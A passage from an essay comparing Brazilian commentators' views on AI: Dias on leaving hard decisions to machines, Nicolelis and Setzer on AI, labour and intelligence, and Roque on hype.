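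The headline was right about the direction. Mass production had arrived within two years if the term covers batches of a few thousand, but by the end of 2025 the robots were not yet mass-produced in the sense that cars or telephones are. Shipment figures also don't measure how many of the robots do useful work.

### Who should make the hard decisions

Dias's other remark on AI is a warning about handing it hard decisions, made in the Peterson column's passage on the trolley problem. He gives the reasoning behind the idea in the first person: if I hesitate to sacrifice the one "loser", I won't be able to do it, so I must act before compassion overcomes me. He accepts that humans are intrinsically biased, but thinks this premise leads too easily to that conclusion.

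If compassion is only an interference, a machine without any is ideally suited to pull the lever.

In this remark, Dias accepts that people are biased but considers this alone a poor argument for handing the decision to AI. His remark doesn't imply that AI is as biased as people are, or that judges and doctors shouldn't consult it before deciding for themselves. He also doesn't take a position here on what the law should allow.

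He gives no reasons, but there are good ones. People's bias has to be compared with the machine's, and a system trained on a bank's past lending decisions may learn the loan officers' prejudices along with their expertise. Some decisions are also hard because people disagree about what matters, and they would disagree even if nobody were biased. Deciding when to unplug a dangerous machine is hard too, and a society that left such decisions to AI would have given up part of the protection Dias relies on in the December column.

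### Nicolelis on labour and the brain

Miguel Nicolelis, a Brazilian neuroscientist and pioneer of brain–machine interfaces, is much more dismissive of AI than Dias. Folha published an interview with Nicolelis on 9 July 2023, a week after Dias's essay on metamodernity, under a headline that described AI as marketing for the exploitation of human labour. *Comentários a uma entrevista de Miguel Nicolelis* (Setzer, 2023) reproduces the interview with a running commentary by a computer scientist at the University of São Paulo.

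According to the newspaper's summary, Nicolelis regards ChatGPT as a marketing tool because it creates inequality between employers and workers. His reasoning may be that an employer who can plausibly threaten to replace staff with software can hold down their pay, even if the software isn't very good. This worry differs from the one in Dias's opening because the danger comes from the machine's owners, and being able to unplug the machine doesn't help workers if only the owners can do it.

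Nicolelis also denies that AI is intelligent. He says intelligence is a product of natural selection and emerges when organisms interact with their environment and with one another, so algorithms are not intelligent "by definition". He finds it absurd to call a language model cleverer than a person because it writes quickly, and says the tortoise is slow but extremely intelligent.

Dias's second objection starts from a similar observation, that some knowledge comes from being in a place. But engineers can try to give a machine a body, and Dias goes on to write about robots. Nicolelis's barrier would remain however well the robots learned, because they would still not be organisms. The DeepMind agent interacts with its surroundings and with another individual, but it still does not meet Nicolelis's definition. Arguing from a definition settles what to call the machine but does not help predict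 what it will be able to do, which a worker whose job is at risk needs to know.

Setzer agrees with much of the interview but objects to another of its claims, that because people made AI, it isn't artificial. By that standard, he replies, a tractor would be natural. He says programs have an "incorporated" intelligence, put there by their makers, but only human beings have creative intelligence. He also says computers make logical choices but never decisions, which would be a much stronger reason than Dias gives for leaving hard decisions to people. But this view depends on a belief in free will that, as Setzer admits, not everyone shares. He also suggests that the brain doesn't produce thought, which very few neuroscientists would accept.

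Nicolelis is more convincing about his own field. He complains that the historian Yuval Noah Harari misread his experiments on brain-to-brain interfaces as a step towards mind-reading. He says the experiments transmitted motor commands between brains, and insists that reading someone's mind "will never happen". Setzer explains the underlying method. Sensors in a monkey's brain pick up electrical impulses, and a mathematical function, probably a fairly simple statistical one in the early work, converts them into movements of a cursor or a robot's legs. The researchers didn't need to know how the brain produced the impulses. This is a good reason to doubt that controlling a cursor amounts to reading thoughts, but the limits of those experiments can't establish that mind-reading will never happen.

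By 2026 Nicolelis had widened his criticism. Brasil 247's *Nicolelis alerta para riscos da IA e critica data centers no Brasil* (2026) reported on 10 June his warning that the advance of AI without public debate threatens Brazil's sovereignty, education, work, democracy and infrastructure. In an interview published on 17 August, Terra's *Miguel Nicolelis reflete sobre impacto real da IA* (2026), he said that the end of AI would make no difference to ordinary people. He also said that a society ever more bound up with AI would be "a future without a future", and spoke of a "marketing of fear" around the technology.

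Nicolelis's June and August positions are hard to reconcile. If AI threatens people's work and schooling, its disappearance would make a difference to them. Perhaps he means that ordinary people benefit little from AI now and will be harmed by it later, which would be consistent. Even so, the many people who use chatbots for homework, work or advice would notice if those tools vanished. If the "marketing of fear" includes stories about machines taking over, he and Dias both distrust those stories, but Dias raises practical objections to them while Nicolelis asks who is promoting them.

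### Roque on hype

In a Folha essay of 11 April 2026, Tatiana Roque, a historian of mathematics at the Federal University of Rio de Janeiro, argued against hype that demeans human thought. She cites the British mathematician Alan Turing's 1950 prediction that by the end of the century people would speak of thinking machines without expecting to be contradicted. Roque takes this to mean that people would have forgotten the debate about what human thought means. Nicolelis and Setzer were still arguing about it in 2023, so Turing's prediction was at least premature.

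Roque warns that a lack of humility about what we know, while the technology is developing so fast, could cause great catastrophes. She differs most here from the opening of Dias's column, which answers the fear of a machine that turns on people. Overconfident people would be enough to cause the catastrophes she fears, and unplugging the machine is a weak defence because they would see no reason to do it. Her concern is closer to Dias's remark in the Peterson column, where he resists the idea that machines should rule because humans are biased.

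She also begins with a spectacle, in which all Paris runs to see a flautist, most likely the mechanical flute player that Jacques de Vaucanson exhibited there in 1738. The kung fu robots of the New Year gala similarly drew an enormous audience before anyone had found much regular work for them. Dias's "turning point" is compatible with Roque's view that the technology's course isn't fixed if it describes what manufacturers had begun to do in 2023, but not if it means that a world full of humanoid robots had become inevitable.
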